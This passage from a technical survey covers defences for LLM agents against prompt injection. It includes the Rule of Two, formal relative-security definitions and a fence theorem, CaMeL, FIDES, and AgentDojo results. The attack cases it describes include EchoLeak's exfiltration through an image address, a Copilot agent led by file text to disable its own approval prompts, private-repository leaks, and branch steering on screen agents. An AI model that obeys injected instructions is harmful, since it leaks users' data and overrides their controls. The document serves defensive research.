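Akhond and colleagues treat the items as reported concerns, not as confirmed vulnerabilities. Public posts overrepresent visible failures and omit disclosures that nobody noticed. The filter may also have missed relevant posts. A check of 200 posts that both models had rejected found none, but the true rate could still be about 1.5%. Among the roughly 24,000 rejected posts, that would be about 360 relevant ones, more than twice the number in the study. The researchers describe their counts as lower bounds.

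Akhond and colleagues also extracted 543 pieces of security advice from the Reddit comments. The most common, at 27%, was to limit what the agent can access, for instance with a token that only lets it propose code changes. Another 17% recommended containers, virtual machines or similar containment. They conclude that users are making up for weak built-in safeguards and that such controls should be on by default.

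OpenClaw's maintainers disagree about at least some of the defaults. They close reports that treat gateway-wide access to sessions as a vulnerability in itself, and reports of prompt injection that bypasses no policy, login or sandbox. That position is consistent if each gateway serves one person or a team whose members trust each other. The study's categories do not include how many people used each gateway, so it is unclear from them how often owners meet that condition.

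## What can an agent still do after it has read untrusted content?

Session isolation can keep Alice's messages out of Bob's context, but a supplier's email belongs in the session that pays the invoice. After the model reads untrusted content such as this email, the harm an injection can do depends on the agent's remaining authority, which is whatever the system will still carry out at the model's request. The invoice assistant keeps all its authority after reading Bob's email, so it can still search the mailbox, fetch web pages and make payments.

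### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers have two well-known rules of thumb for deciding which abilities an agent may combine. For the first, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining tools that together give an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send that data out. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three. Removing any one prevents the theft, just as blocking any one of the three flows would have stopped the leak in Trail of Bits' browser test.

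Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers a wider range of harm. Its example is Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that summarises new mail from various senders, reads the existing inbox for context and sends replies. The rule, as Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces it, allows an agent at most two of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
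- It can change state or communicate externally.

Email-Bot has all three properties. For such agents, the rule requires supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*. With human approval, the rule's protection depends on how carefully someone reads the requests. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) quotes Meta as saying that a similarly named policy for Chromium, the open-source browser project, inspired the rule.

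Both rules are meant to prevent only some harms. Willison is concerned with stolen data. Meta offers its rule as a stopgap "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection", and aims to avoid only the "highest impact consequences".

An agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm, although the diagram that accompanies the Rule of Two labels every pair "Safe". If an agent reads public comments and can edit a company's website, an injection can make it publish a false announcement even though it has no access to private data. An injection can also make an agent that reads mail and private files, but cannot take actions, put a thief's account number in its answer, and the user may then pay the thief.

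A defender of the Rule of Two could reply that the website is a sensitive system, so the first agent has all three properties. That is reasonable, but it makes almost anything worth protecting a sensitive system, and the result then depends on how the developer classifies each one. The gap in the trifecta is clearer, because a thief can redirect a payment without any private data leaving the agent.

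Neither rule accounts for the order of events, either. An agent that sends its only message before it reads a stranger's email is much safer than one that reads the email first, even if both have the same tools.

### Why forbidding all influence rejects useful agents

Noninterference, a standard definition in computer science of a system that leaks nothing, requires that what an outside observer sees not depend on secret data at all. Dongol argues that this is too strong for agents. Suppose Alice authorises a calendar assistant to answer emailed meeting requests with her availability. Anyone who sends a request learns something private, so the assistant violates noninterference even when it does only what she authorised.

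The classical definition of integrity has the same problem. It forbids untrusted inputs from influencing trusted outputs, but an agent that pays the amount stated on an invoice has to let the invoice influence the payment.

Researchers usually handle this by writing exceptions. A declassification policy lists the secrets a program may release, and an endorsement specifies which untrusted values the program may act on. Because an agent gets a new task with each request, someone would have to write these exceptions for every request.

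A model can follow an injected instruction without making the agent insecure. If a stranger's email instructs the calendar assistant to send Alice's availability, and it does, the stranger learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

Dongol therefore defines security by comparison with a second agent, called the reference, instead of a written policy. He considers plan-then-execute agents, in which a trusted planner fixes the sequence of steps from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted content. A runtime monitor, which is trusted code outside the model, allows or denies each tool call and each read. The reference agent has the same plan and monitor as the deployed agent, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted content. It still uses that content as data, so it pays the amount on the invoice. The deployed agent is secure relative to the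 reference if an attacker who uses an injection gets only what they could also get from the reference.

The approach comes from research on processors that predict what a program will do next and run those instructions early. In that research, the reference is the same program run without prediction.

### Relative security and relative integrity

Let $O$ be the deployed agent, $V$ the reference agent, and $\tau$ a run, meaning one complete execution. For each run, Dongol records three sequences:

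- $Sec(\tau)$ contains the secrets, which are the values the agent reads from trusted sources, such as Alice's calendar.
- $Act(\tau)$ contains the attacker's actions, which are the untrusted contents the agent reads.
- $Obs(\tau)$ contains the attacker's observations, which are the permitted calls on tools the attacker can see.

Two runs form a leak if the attacker does the same thing in both but observes something different, because the difference must then come from the user's data. The deployed agent has relative security if the reference can reproduce each of its leaks with the same secrets. For all runs $\tau_1, \tau_2$ of $O$ with

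$$Act(\tau_1) = Act(\tau_2) \quad\text{and}\quad Obs(\tau_1) \neq Obs(\tau_2),$$

there must be runs $\hat\tau_1, \hat\tau_2$ of $V$ with

$$Act(\hat\tau_1) = Act(\hat\tau_2), \quad Obs(\hat\tau_1) \neq Obs(\hat\tau_2), \quad Sec(\hat\tau_1) = Sec(\tau_1), \quad Sec(\hat\tau_2) = Sec(\tau_2).$$

Each reference run must also start with the same memory as the run it matches, but the attacker's content may differ between $O$ and $V$. So the calendar assistant passes, because a genuine meeting request makes the reference reveal the same calendar as the injection did. If the assistant could also read a password-reset code and an injection made it send the code, the assistant would fail, because no email makes the reference send a reset code.

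Relative security limits only the disclosure that an injection adds to what the plan already discloses. Dongol proves that if the reference reveals at most a given part of the secrets, a relatively secure agent also reveals at most that part. A developer can therefore check a disclosure limit without considering injections.

The freedom to choose a different input also makes the definition rather weak. Suppose the reference lets anyone guess a secret number and answers only whether the guess is right, while an injection makes the deployed agent send the number itself. An attacker could use the reference to tell any two numbers apart by guessing one of them, so the agent has relative security even though the attacker gets the whole number at once. The agent fails a stricter version, uniform relative security, which requires the reference's input to depend only on what the attacker originally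 sent, not on the secret.

Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, extends the comparison from what an attacker can learn to what an attacker can cause. He records the trusted inputs and the effects of each run in the order they occur, and calls this sequence $TE(\tau)$. Effects are the tool requests that the monitor allows. If an agent reads the user's task, pays Bob £100 and then reads a cancellation from the user, the sequence is

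$$TE(\tau) = [\text{task},\ \text{pay}(\text{Bob}, 100),\ \text{cancel}].$$

The invoice does not appear because it is untrusted. Let $T(\tau)$ be the trusted inputs alone, here the task and the cancellation. If two runs have the same $T$ but different $TE$, something other than the user's input changed what the agent did. Relative integrity requires that the reference could have produced both sequences. For all runs $\tau_1, \tau_2$ of $O$ with

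$$T(\tau_1) = T(\tau_2) \quad\text{and}\quad TE(\tau_1) \neq TE(\tau_2),$$

there must be runs $\hat\tau_1, \hat\tau_2$ of $V$, from matching starting states, with

$$TE(\hat\tau_1) = TE(\tau_1) \quad\text{and}\quad TE(\hat\tau_2) = TE(\tau_2).$$

The order matters because an attacker might delay the payment until after the user cancels. The inputs and effects would be the same as before, but a reference that makes no payment after a cancellation could not produce them in that order.

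An agent that always pays both Bob and a thief, regardless of what the invoice contains, passes the test because the attacker's content never changes its behaviour. Dongol therefore treats the payment to the thief as a bug in the agent rather than a vulnerability to injection.

### Four invoices

Dongol illustrates relative integrity with the request to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The reference makes one payment, using the payee and amount in the invoice. The deployed agent has the same plan, but its model follows any instructions in the invoice. The last column shows what would happen if the monitor allowed payments only to accounts on the user's list of known payees.

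| The invoice | The deployed agent | Could the reference do this? | Relative integrity | Effect of a payee list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an ordinary bill | Pays Bob | Yes | Holds | Allows the payment if Bob is listed |
| Asks for a different payee, a thief | Pays the thief | Yes, if the payee field names the thief | Holds | Refuses the payment |
| Asks for an extra payment to a thief | Pays Bob and the thief | No, it pays only once | Fails | Refuses the extra payment |
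| Asks the agent to delete the email afterwards | Pays Bob and deletes the email | No, it never deletes anything for this task | Fails | None, since it checks only payments |

The result for the changed payee is correct, though it may look like a mistake. An attacker who can write an instruction into the invoice can also write the thief's account in the payee field, and the reference would pay that account too, so obeying the instruction gives the attacker nothing new. The weakness is in the plan, which pays whoever the invoice names, and it would remain even if the model never obeyed an injection.

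A payee list is an absolute rule that blocks payments to the thief's account wherever that account appears. However, it would let an injection make the agent pay a listed supplier twice, which relative integrity rules out. The two work well together. If the plan checks the payee against the list, a developer can verify on the reference that payments go only to listed accounts. Relative integrity then extends this result to every run of the deployed agent that an attacker can influence.

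### EchoLeak and attacks that leak nothing

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows that an agent can leak data without doing anything unusual. An attacker's email led Copilot to include an image in its answer, with the user's data in the image's web address. The user's software fetched the image automatically, and the request carried the data to the attacker. A list of allowed domains did not prevent this because one of the allowed addresses forwarded requests elsewhere.

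In Dongol's model, the plan already includes fetching images because legitimate emails contain them. Relative integrity holds because the attacker could have sent an email whose image address already contained the same text, and the reference would have made the same request. Relative security fails because, for any given email, the reference requests the same image regardless of the user's data, while the deployed agent's request changes with that data.

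The failed boundary was between the user's private data and an outgoing request that required no approval. A monitor that looks only for unexpected kinds of calls would miss such a leak. Relative integrity would also fail if the plan called for a text-only answer, because any image request would then be new. Since Microsoft's patch, Copilot reportedly removes embedded images and some kinds of links from incoming external content.

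Other attacks do harm without leaking anything. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, a bill contains an instruction for the agent to make an additional payment to the attacker. The payment reveals only what the attacker wrote, so relative security holds. Relative integrity fails because the reference includes only one payment.

The same verdicts apply to the GitHub Copilot vulnerability CVE-2025-53773. Text in a source file led the agent to turn off its approval prompts and run a command. The authorization boundary failed because the agent could write to the settings file that controlled those prompts. The command in the published report only started a calculator and revealed nothing, but the reference would never have run it. In later versions of the code editor, the user has to turn on automatic approval personally, and the agent asks before it edits the workspace's settings. No private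 data had to leave the agent in either the banking task or the Copilot case, so a developer who checked only for the trifecta could miss both.

### Relative robustness

An agent can have relative security and relative integrity and still be vulnerable, because the reference may reproduce the leak and the effects only in separate runs. Dongol illustrates this with an assistant that holds a customer's booking and a secret code for it. The assistant is supposed to send the booking to anyone whose email quotes the right code, refuse emails with a wrong code and ignore emails with no code. An injected email with no code makes the deployed agent send the booking.

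Suppose two customers have different bookings and codes, and the same injected email obtains both bookings. Relative security holds because an attacker could also have told the customers apart through the reference, by quoting the first customer's code and seeing whether the reference sent a booking or refused. Relative integrity holds because the reference sends each customer's booking when an email quotes that customer's code. But no single email makes the reference send both bookings.

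Relative robustness closes this gap. It requires relative integrity, and it also requires that every leak $\tau_1, \tau_2$ of $O$ have a matching leak $\hat\tau_1, \hat\tau_2$ of $V$ with the same trusted inputs and effects:

$$TE(\hat\tau_1) = TE(\tau_1) \quad\text{and}\quad TE(\hat\tau_2) = TE(\tau_2).$$

The booking assistant rightly fails this test, because the attacker gets bookings without knowing any codes. A support desk whose model checks customers' credentials can fail in the same way. The test is sometimes too strict, because an agent also fails if an attacker could do the same damage through the reference in two separate runs but not in one.

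### The fence theorem

A fence is a rule that withdraws the tools an injection could call no later than the first untrusted read. Let $C$ be the set of tools the monitor currently allows and $R$ the set that the fence withdraws. When the agent reads untrusted content, the monitor makes the change

$$C \;\to\; C \setminus R.$$

Dongol proved that a fence gives an agent relative security, and Dongol later extended the result to relative integrity and relative robustness. The theorem holds for every plan and for every choice of which texts the model obeys, under these conditions:

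1. A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a trusted program carries it out, so the model cannot skip or change a step.
2. Each injection that the model obeys produces a single tool call. The call may include any secret in the agent's memory, but its result does not enter that memory.
3. $R$ contains every tool that an injection can call.
4. The model obeys on a schedule set in advance. It cannot decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's responses.
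5. No trusted input, such as a new message from the user, restores a tool in $R$.
6. Every call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor, and the attacker sees no sign of a denied call.
7. The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their exact timing.

If an agent runs in an endless loop, the theorem also requires that the model eventually stop following injected instructions, because otherwise it would never return to the plan.

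The proof depends on the invariant that $C \cap R = \varnothing$ whenever the context contains untrusted content, so the monitor then allows none of the withdrawn tools. An injected call can occur only under that condition and can use only tools in $R$. The monitor therefore denies the call, nothing changes, and the agent returns to the same step of its plan. The reference agent waits in the meantime, so the two agents have the same effects.

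The proof holds however convincing the injection is, which is a large advantage over defences that depend on a model's success rate. Dongol checked the proof in Isabelle/HOL, so an error in the reasoning is unlikely. The practical risk is that a real system does not meet the proof's conditions. The results concern small formal models of agents, and he did not test the fence on a deployed product.

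The single-call condition is easy to break. If an injection can overwrite a variable in the plan's memory, and the plan later sends that variable in a reply, the agent's own permitted message can leak a secret despite the fence. The guarantee holds again if the system discards whatever an injection writes and the fence also covers any reads the injection could request.

The condition on $R$ is also easy to get wrong. For example, a malicious tool server can hide instructions in one of its tool descriptions, and these can lead the model to misuse a trusted server's mail tool. Dongol shows that withdrawing only the malicious server's tools does not prevent this.

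### Where to put the lock

A plan can also put up the fence itself, with a step called a lock that withdraws the sending tool for the rest of the run. Dongol compares three agents that differ in the position of this step:

- Late Fence reads the email, then a secret, then locks. An injection can send the secret before the lock takes effect.
- Middle Fence reads the email, then locks, then reads the secret. The new secret is safe, but an injection can act just before the lock and send private data that was already in the agent's memory.
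- Early Fence locks before it reads the email, so an injection never has access to the sending tool.

Locking an agent just before it handles a secret may be too late, because the dangerous call comes from the injected text and the model may make it at any point after reading that text. The same approach works for processors because the dangerous instruction is already in the program, so a barrier can go right before it.

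### When to restore the tools

An agent that serves many requests must eventually get its tools back. Dongol considers an assistant that repeatedly reads a private report, posts it to Alice's workspace and then reads an email to show her. The assistant loses the sending tool each time it reads an email.

In the version called Stale Loop, the fence works as designed during the first round, but the next report restores the tool. The previous email is still in the model's context, so the model can now follow its injected instructions and send the new report to the attacker.

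Session Loop starts a fresh session for each round. It clears the context before restoring the sending tool, so the model never has untrusted text and that tool at the same time. Dongol calls this a session fence. A fresh session must remove everything the model kept from untrusted content, including any long-term memory that would be reloaded.

### How common defences compare

The table gives Dongol's verdicts on fences and three other common defences. In most of his examples, an assistant holds a secret and reads an email from the attacker.

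| Defence | Relative security | Relative integrity | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Fence at the first untrusted read | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Lock before the email | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Lock between the email and the secret | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Lock after the email and the secret | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Tools restored with the old email in context | Fails | Fails | Fails |
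| Tools restored in a fresh session | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Call budget spent before the email | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Call budget still available after the email | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Allow-list for arguments | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Marking untrusted text | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A verdict of "Holds" is more general in some rows than in others. The fence theorem covers many plans and injections, but some of the other verdicts apply only to the attack in the example.

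A call budget limits how many times the agent may use a tool, but not what each call contains. Suppose the calendar assistant may send one message and has access to a reset code. If it reads the email before sending its message, an injection can make it send the code, and the monitor then blocks the legitimate reply. If it has already sent its message when it reads the email, an injection can't make it send another.

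The allow-list permits requests only to a newsletter's web address, with no data attached. An injected request for the newsletter reveals nothing, so relative security holds. Relative integrity fails because the plan never makes that request. The relative security result covers only the two emails Dongol modelled. A different injection could request either the newsletter or a forbidden address, depending on a secret. An attacker who can see whether the newsletter request went out would then learn something about the secret.

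Marking untrusted text, as Spotlighting does, fails because the proof allows for the worst possible model. For any marking that keeps different texts distinct, a model could react to the marked text exactly as another model reacts to the original. Marking can still help if the actual model respects it, but the proof can't establish whether the model does. The adaptive attacks on Spotlighting described earlier suggest that developers should not rely on marking.

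The undefended example also supports the idea behind the trifecta. Its agent summarises emails and knows a private account number. The agent is relatively secure with only the inbox tool or only the web tool, but if it has both, an injected email can make it send the number out.

However, removing a tool does not always improve the verdict. Suppose the plan, by design, sends a secret to the attacker through a messaging tool, and an injection can send the same secret through a web request. The agent is relatively secure because the reference also reveals the secret. If the monitor withdraws only the messaging tool, the reference no longer reveals the secret, so the web request becomes a new leak.

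### What a fence costs

A fence that withdraws the payment tool when the assistant opens Bob's email stops every injected payment, but also the payment the user asked for. Dongol finds this in his model of the AgentDojo banking task, where the fence blocks payment of the legitimate bill. A list of known payees blocks far fewer legitimate payments, but it stops injected payments only if they go to accounts that are not on the list.

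The three definitions do not measure this loss. The reference agent runs under the same monitor, so it can't pay the bill either, and the two agents still match. Even a monitor that denied every call would satisfy all three definitions, so developers have to measure separately how many tasks the agent can still complete.

A reported attack on agents connected to GitHub shows the same trade-off. A user asked an agent to look at the open issues in a public code repository and address them. A stranger's issue led the agent to publish information from the user's private repositories in a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could read. The authorization boundary failed because the agent could still publish to the public repository after reading the issue. In Dongol's model, withdrawing that permission at the first untrusted read prevents the leak, but it would also block any pull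 request needed to address the issues.

A session fence could restore some of the lost functionality. The plan could read the invoice, store the payee and the amount in its own memory, start a fresh session and then pay. The payment tool would become available again only after the email had left the model's context, but the plan would still have the stored values. The theorem covers this arrangement, and the legitimate payment goes through.

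So does a payment to a thief whose account appears in the payee field. The plan also needs a reliable way to extract the payee and the amount from the email. If a model extracts them, an injection can corrupt the values it returns without making any tool call, which breaks the theorem's single-call condition.

### What the theorem does not cover

Dongol leaves out tools whose replies depend on what the agent asks. An attacker who runs a search engine, for instance, sees the query, which may contain private data, and can then choose the reply. In the formal model, a call returns only whether the monitor allowed it. He also leaves out systems with several agents and does not check whether the planner turned the user's request into the right plan.

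The theorem's most important exclusion is an agent whose model chooses each call as it goes. The invoice assistant as first described is one, because its model decides to make the payment only after reading the email. A monitor could still keep any injected payment from reaching the bank by withdrawing the payment tool once the assistant has read the email. But the theorem does not apply, because the agent has no plan fixed before the first untrusted read, and so there is no reference agent to compare it with.

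## How can an agent use untrusted content without taking orders from it?

A fence protects the invoice assistant by withdrawing the payment tool, but then the assistant can't pay Bob's bill. Other designs keep the tool available and limit what the email can influence. For example, the assistant may take the amount of a payment from the email, but not the decision to make one.

### The dual-LLM pattern

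Willison proposed the basic arrangement, the dual-LLM pattern, in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request, plans the work and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools, so an injection that takes it over can change only the text it returns.

That text could carry the injection onward, so the privileged model does not read it either. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes a version in which an ordinary program, the orchestrator, stores each answer under a name. To pay Bob's invoice, the privileged model asks for the account number in the email and receives only the name `$ACCOUNT$`. It passes that name to the payment tool, and the orchestrator fills in the real number when it runs the tool.

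The email can no longer add a second payment or make the assistant forward the user's mail. However, it still supplies the account number, and the pattern alone does not check whose account it is.

### CaMeL: the plan as a program

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds a way to check such values. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a Python program. For the invoice, a simplified version might be:

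```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Bob")
bill = quarantined_model("Find the account and the amount", email)
pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

CaMeL then works as follows:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the request and the tool descriptions. The descriptions have to specify the structure of each tool's results, because the program must take apart data that the model will never see.
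2. A special interpreter runs the program. It keeps the email as a variable and never adds it to the privileged model's context.
3. Where the program needs to make sense of free text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which returns structured values such as an account and an amount.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may receive it. It also tracks which values the program computed from which, so the account number inherits the email's label.
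5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the arguments and their labels. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a policy is an ordinary Python function that returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

A policy might forbid sending an email whose text derives from private data the recipient has no right to read. For payments, it might require that the account come from a source other than an email.

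Untrusted data can determine which of the program's branches runs. If the program pays overdue bills today and schedules the rest, a false due date can trigger an early payment. But no text in the email can add a branch. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. It covers which tools the program calls and in what order, while the policies have to protect the values passed to those tools.

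CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so they have no natural way to require that something eventually happen, such as the agent paying for or cancelling every booking it holds. *CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, to cover such requirements.

### FIDES: labels that decide what the planner sees

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Its planner is a model that chooses one tool call at a time, without needing a complete plan in advance. FIDES hides from the planner any result that would reduce what the planner may do next.

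Every value has two labels. The integrity label is $\mathbf{T}$ for trusted or $\mathbf{U}$ for untrusted, and the confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the value. When the system derives a new value from two others, it combines their labels with an operation called a join, written $\sqcup$:

$$(i_1, R_1) \sqcup (i_2, R_2) = (i_1 \sqcup i_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2), \qquad \mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}.$$

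A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. Similarly, if Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

The planner's context also has a label, the join of the labels of everything in it. Any call the planner chooses gets the context's label, because nobody can tell which part of the context influenced the model. FIDES therefore puts a tool result in the context only if adding it would leave the context's label unchanged. Otherwise it stores the result in a variable and shows the planner the variable's name.

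Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted.
- A tool may send information only if everyone who will receive it is among its permitted readers.

The second policy does not stop an injection from causing a message, but it limits what the message can reveal.

The labels track data that the agent copies or summarises, but not what someone could infer from the agent's choices. If the agent contacts a clinic only when a private file mentions an illness, anyone who sees the call learns something about the file, even if the message is empty. Costa and colleagues accept this because a rule against all such inferences would forbid most publicly visible calls after the agent reads anything private.

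### When the planner may look at hidden content

The planner can pass a hidden value to a tool by name, or ask a quarantined model a question about it. The answer goes into a new variable. That variable's label combines the context's label with the labels of every variable the question used. Neither step changes the context's label.

In FIDES, the planner can also inspect a variable, which copies the variable's content into the context. The context then takes on the variable's label. After the planner inspects an email, its context is untrusted, and the first policy blocks every consequential call the planner chooses from then on.

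Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the content. Suppose the user asks it to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner needs to know whether there is a request before it can choose the next call. Costa and colleagues handle this by adding the type of the answer to its label. The types form an order by how much information they can carry:

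$$\text{yes/no} \;\sqsubseteq\; \text{a choice from a fixed list} \;\sqsubseteq\; \text{free text}.$$

The system forces the quarantined model to answer in the chosen type. A yes-or-no answer is a single bit, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy can let the planner create the event even after reading the answer. The planner asks a second question to get the date and participants, then passes them to the calendar by name. An attacker can still cause a false "yes" that leads to an unwanted calendar entry.

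### The invoice's account number, label by label

The table follows the request to pay Bob's invoice through FIDES, assuming that only the user and Bob may read the email.

| Item | Integrity | Permitted readers | What the planner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | $\mathbf{T}$ | Anyone | The full text |
| The body of Bob's email | $\mathbf{U}$ | User, Bob | A variable name |
| The account number that the quarantined model finds in it | $\mathbf{U}$ | User, Bob | A second variable name |
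| The choice of the payment tool | $\mathbf{T}$ | Anyone | Its own decision |
| The payment call with the account filled in | $\mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}$ | User, Bob | Whether the call ran |

Under the first policy, FIDES blocks the payment because one argument is untrusted. If a looser policy checked only the choice of tool, FIDES would allow the payment, even if a thief had changed the account number.

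A policy can be more precise, because each argument has its own label. It could require a trusted account and accept an untrusted amount up to a limit. The planner would then take only the amount from the email and look up Bob's account number in the user's list of payees. That number has the label $\mathbf{T}$ because the user named Bob in the request and the list is trusted, so the payment goes through if the amount is within the limit.

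This fails if Bob has forwarded a supplier's invoice, because the supplier's name then comes from the email, and a lookup that uses an untrusted name returns an untrusted result. With FIDES's typed answers, the planner can instead list the known suppliers' accounts and have the quarantined model pick the one on the invoice. The answer is still untrusted, but the policy could accept it because it is a choice from a fixed list. By manipulating that choice, an injection could at worst send the money to the wrong known supplier. If the supplier is new, someone still has to confirm the account.

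### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's four settings. They compared it with a basic planner, which puts every result in its context, and a variable-passing planner, which never reads the contents of its variables. After manual review, they excluded from the attack counts the cases they judged not to be real successes.

| Planner | Policy checks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
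|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Basic | On | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| Variable-passing | On | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% | 0 |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES | On | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The percentages are the share of tasks each planner completed with no attack. With the policy checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because the labels alone did not stop the planner from inspecting untrusted variables and then acting on them.

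Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the basic planner when both run under the same policies. Its average completion rate across the four settings is 50%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. A stronger model recovers some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%, and with the checks off it came within 6.3% of the basic planner overall.

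Some of the failures were GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing variable names or making an unnecessary call that lowered the context's integrity. Others occurred because the agent attempted actions the policies were designed to block. In 44% of the banking tasks and 5% of the workspace tasks, the right sequence of calls depends on what the agent reads. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies prevent.

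AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on. The review discounted them because, for example, the policy permitted the action or the attack changed only some text. A user who acted on an altered summary might still consider the attack successful.

The experiment also had unusually good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every place where an injection could appear. A company that deploys FIDES has to work out for itself which fields outsiders can write to.

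### CaMeL with newer models

In AutoDojo's tests on GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every attack but cut task completion by more than half. Peters-Gill and colleagues have since tested CaMeL with newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents, each protected by CaMeL, and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and configuration.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success with CaMeL |
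|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the remaining successful attacks happened where one agent had copied untrusted text into its instructions to another. An extension that keeps untrusted text separate from instructions reduced these attacks to zero.

They configured no policies, so these results come from the fixed programs alone. Nothing in the test would have stopped a payment to an altered account number. The rates are probably low because AgentDojo's attackers mostly want an action that the user never requested. The benchmark shows no benefit from CaMeL for GPT-5.5, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model.

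CaMeL still reduced the number of tasks completed. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent assigns professional tasks to four specialised ones, the completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points. This suggests that stronger models cope better with planning without seeing the untrusted content, though the trend is not perfectly regular. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's inventors, also co-wrote this study, so it is not a fully independent replication.

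### Agents that operate a screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts both CaMeL and FIDES to agents that control a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. These agents seem a poor fit for planning in advance because they normally take a new screenshot before each action. The screen may show anything, so a plan written in advance cannot specify where a button will be. The adaptation is based on the reasoning that most screens are predictable in outline even if their details vary.

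In the CaMeL version, the planner writes one long program that covers the situations it predicts. At each step, a quarantined model describes the screen, a second check compares the description with a condition such as "a login page is open", and the program takes the matching branch. To click a button, the program uses coordinates from the quarantined model. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, while CaMeL's AgentDojo programs had about 5 tool calls and 4 branches.

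Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. The 57% is a share of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation, and it counts a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On a single attempt, the isolated system completed 28% of them. For the small model UI-TARS, the success rate rose from 24.4% to 29.0%, but the higher figure allows three attempts and would be about 22% with one.

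Their CaMeL version used 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The FIDES version completed a similar share of tasks within five attempts but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because it sends the planner the whole history at every step.

An injection cannot add an action to the program, but it can deceive the quarantined model about what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The program ran its routine for closing such notices, and the click took the agent to an attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code stopped the attack for one advertisement format but not another. Asking a second model to confirm each answer also failed, unless that model was so strict that it rejected many legitimate pages.

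CaMeL's policies help little when an agent acts by clicking on a screen. A policy can distinguish a payment from a calendar entry by the name of the tool, but every click calls the same tool, and its effect depends on what is at the clicked coordinates.

### What each pattern gives up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues place CaMeL in a family of six design patterns. The patterns share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Each pattern achieves this by making the agent less general.

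| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model translates a request into one of a set of predefined actions and never sees the results | Any use of what an action returns | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Changing the steps in response to what it finds | Alter the contents of a planned message |
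| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Free-form reasoning across documents | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A planner handles the quarantined model's answers only by name | A planner that understands the content | Return a false answer |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Any step the program did not anticipate | Return a false value to the program |
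| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request from the context once the model has acted on it | Details of the request in the final reply | Influence the first action |

Context minimisation defends against a different attacker, a user who tries to manipulate the agent. For example, a car dealer's chatbot can turn a customer's message into a database search and delete the message before writing its reply. A demand for a huge discount then has no effect on the quote.

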